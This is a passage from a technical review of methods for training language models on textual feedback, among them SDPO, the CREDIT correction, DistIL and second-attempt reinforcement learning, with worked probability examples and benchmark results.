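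Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, use another language model to process each customer's next message before training. It sorts the message by type, discards it if the customer has merely changed the subject, and otherwise writes a short explanation of what was unsatisfactory. The shopping agent's second reading includes this explanation and the response the customer was reacting to. The explanation can resolve an ambiguous complaint, but if it is wrong, it would misdirect the whole update, much as a wrong highlight would.

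### Credit for words that fit any question

A change in probability can also reflect something other than the mistake. Shen and colleagues looked at SDPO's token advantages for a programming problem about binary strings and found that a routine import statement and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" got about as much credit as the choice of algorithm.

They explain this by assuming that the model's two readings are consistent with a single probability distribution over responses and feedback. The advantages in a response then add up to

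log [P(feedback | prompt, response) / P(feedback | prompt)].

This measures how much more predictable the response makes the feedback. Words specific to the problem can make the feedback more predictable, but so can stock phrases associated with successful answers in general.

The CREDIT correction has the model read the same response and feedback again after an unrelated prompt. It subtracts a tenth of each token's log-probability in that reading from the token's advantage. This adds 0.46 to the advantage of a token with a 1% chance after the unrelated prompt, but only 0.01 to that of a token with a 90% chance, so credit shifts towards tokens that fit this problem in particular.

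CREDIT raised the average score across four sciences and a test of tool use from 66.0 to 67.0 for Qwen3-8B and from 63.8 to 68.2 for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. More than half of Olmo's gain came from biology, where each score has a margin of error of more than 11 points. The gain on coding problems was 1.7 points. Stronger corrections made the results worse. The generic credit seems real, but removing it has brought modest benefits so far. Shen and colleagues tested only structured feedback, such as correct answers and program errors, not user complaints.

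The same formula can also reward the mistake that users complain about. Suppose users complain after half of the answers that continue past "YES" and after 5% of those that stop there. If the model continues 60% of the time, Bayes' rule implies that 94% of the answers that drew a complaint had continued. If the model treated the complaint as evidence about what it had written, it would therefore raise the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.60 to 0.94, giving the comma an advantage of +0.45. SDPO penalises the comma only if the model follows the instruction to treat the message as guidance. Both the sign and the location of the advantage therefore depend on how the model interprets the complaint.

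### Mistakes that begin earlier

SDPO gives each token credit only for the change in its own probability. If the Suez history gives the wrong opening year, 1896, because it wrongly dates the start of digging to 1886, the model may lower the probability of 1896 on rereading but not that of 1886.

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that such local credit can lead to a worse policy. In their example, a response has two tokens. The first can be a, b or c, and only b earns a reward. The student is the model without feedback, and the teacher is the model with feedback. Both initially choose the first token at random, and their predictions for the second token match after b or c. After a, their predictions differ, and the student is too limited to reduce the gap below log 2.

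There is no disagreement at the first token, so local credit leaves its probabilities unchanged and the student scores 1/3. Sequence-level credit also counts the disagreement that follows token a, so token a becomes half as likely as b or c, because e^(−log 2) = 1/2. The probabilities of a, b and c become 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, and the student scores 2/5.

The example depends on b earning the reward. If a earned it instead, local credit would still earn 1/3, but sequence-level credit would earn only 1/5. The teacher earns 1/3 in either case, so its disagreement with the student contains no information about the reward. The proof shows that local credit can be suboptimal, but it doesn't show that sequence-level credit is better in general.

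The experiments give that broader claim some support. Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, passes later disagreement back to earlier tokens. On materials science questions, DistIL consistently outperformed a version that used only local credit. After five hours of training on four sciences, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO, but the two methods also measure disagreement differently, so sequence-level credit doesn't explain the whole gap.

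The difference in measurement matters because a lower probability doesn't always mean that an answer is bad. Suppose three possible answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0:

| Answer's value | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | +1.79 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 5% | −2.20 |
| 0 | 50% | 65% | +0.26 |

The teacher is better on average, at 0.325 against the student's 0.275. But the large penalty on the middling answer frees up probability, and most of it goes to the worthless answer. Agrawal and colleagues show that a small, idealised step of SDPO's kind therefore lowers the student's average. A student that matched this teacher exactly would still reach 0.325, so the risk is in individual updates, which matters when each complaint produces only a few.

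### Training on the second attempt

Training can also use a critique without assigning credit to particular parts of the faulty response. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question, read a critique and try again. They then train the model to make the second attempt more likely when it sees only the original question.

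Each second attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts are right and all of the second attempts are, each second attempt has an advantage of +0.75. Subtracting the average reward of the second attempts, as GRPO normally would, would make each advantage zero, and the model would learn nothing from these attempts.

The method beat ordinary GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Standard reinforcement learning over both attempts taught the model to use critiques but barely improved its first attempts. Song and colleagues use the critique to produce a better answer, but every token in that answer gets the same advantage, including those in sentences that were already fine. Unlike SDPO, the method also needs a reward for each attempt, which for prose means relying on a judge's score for the whole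 response.
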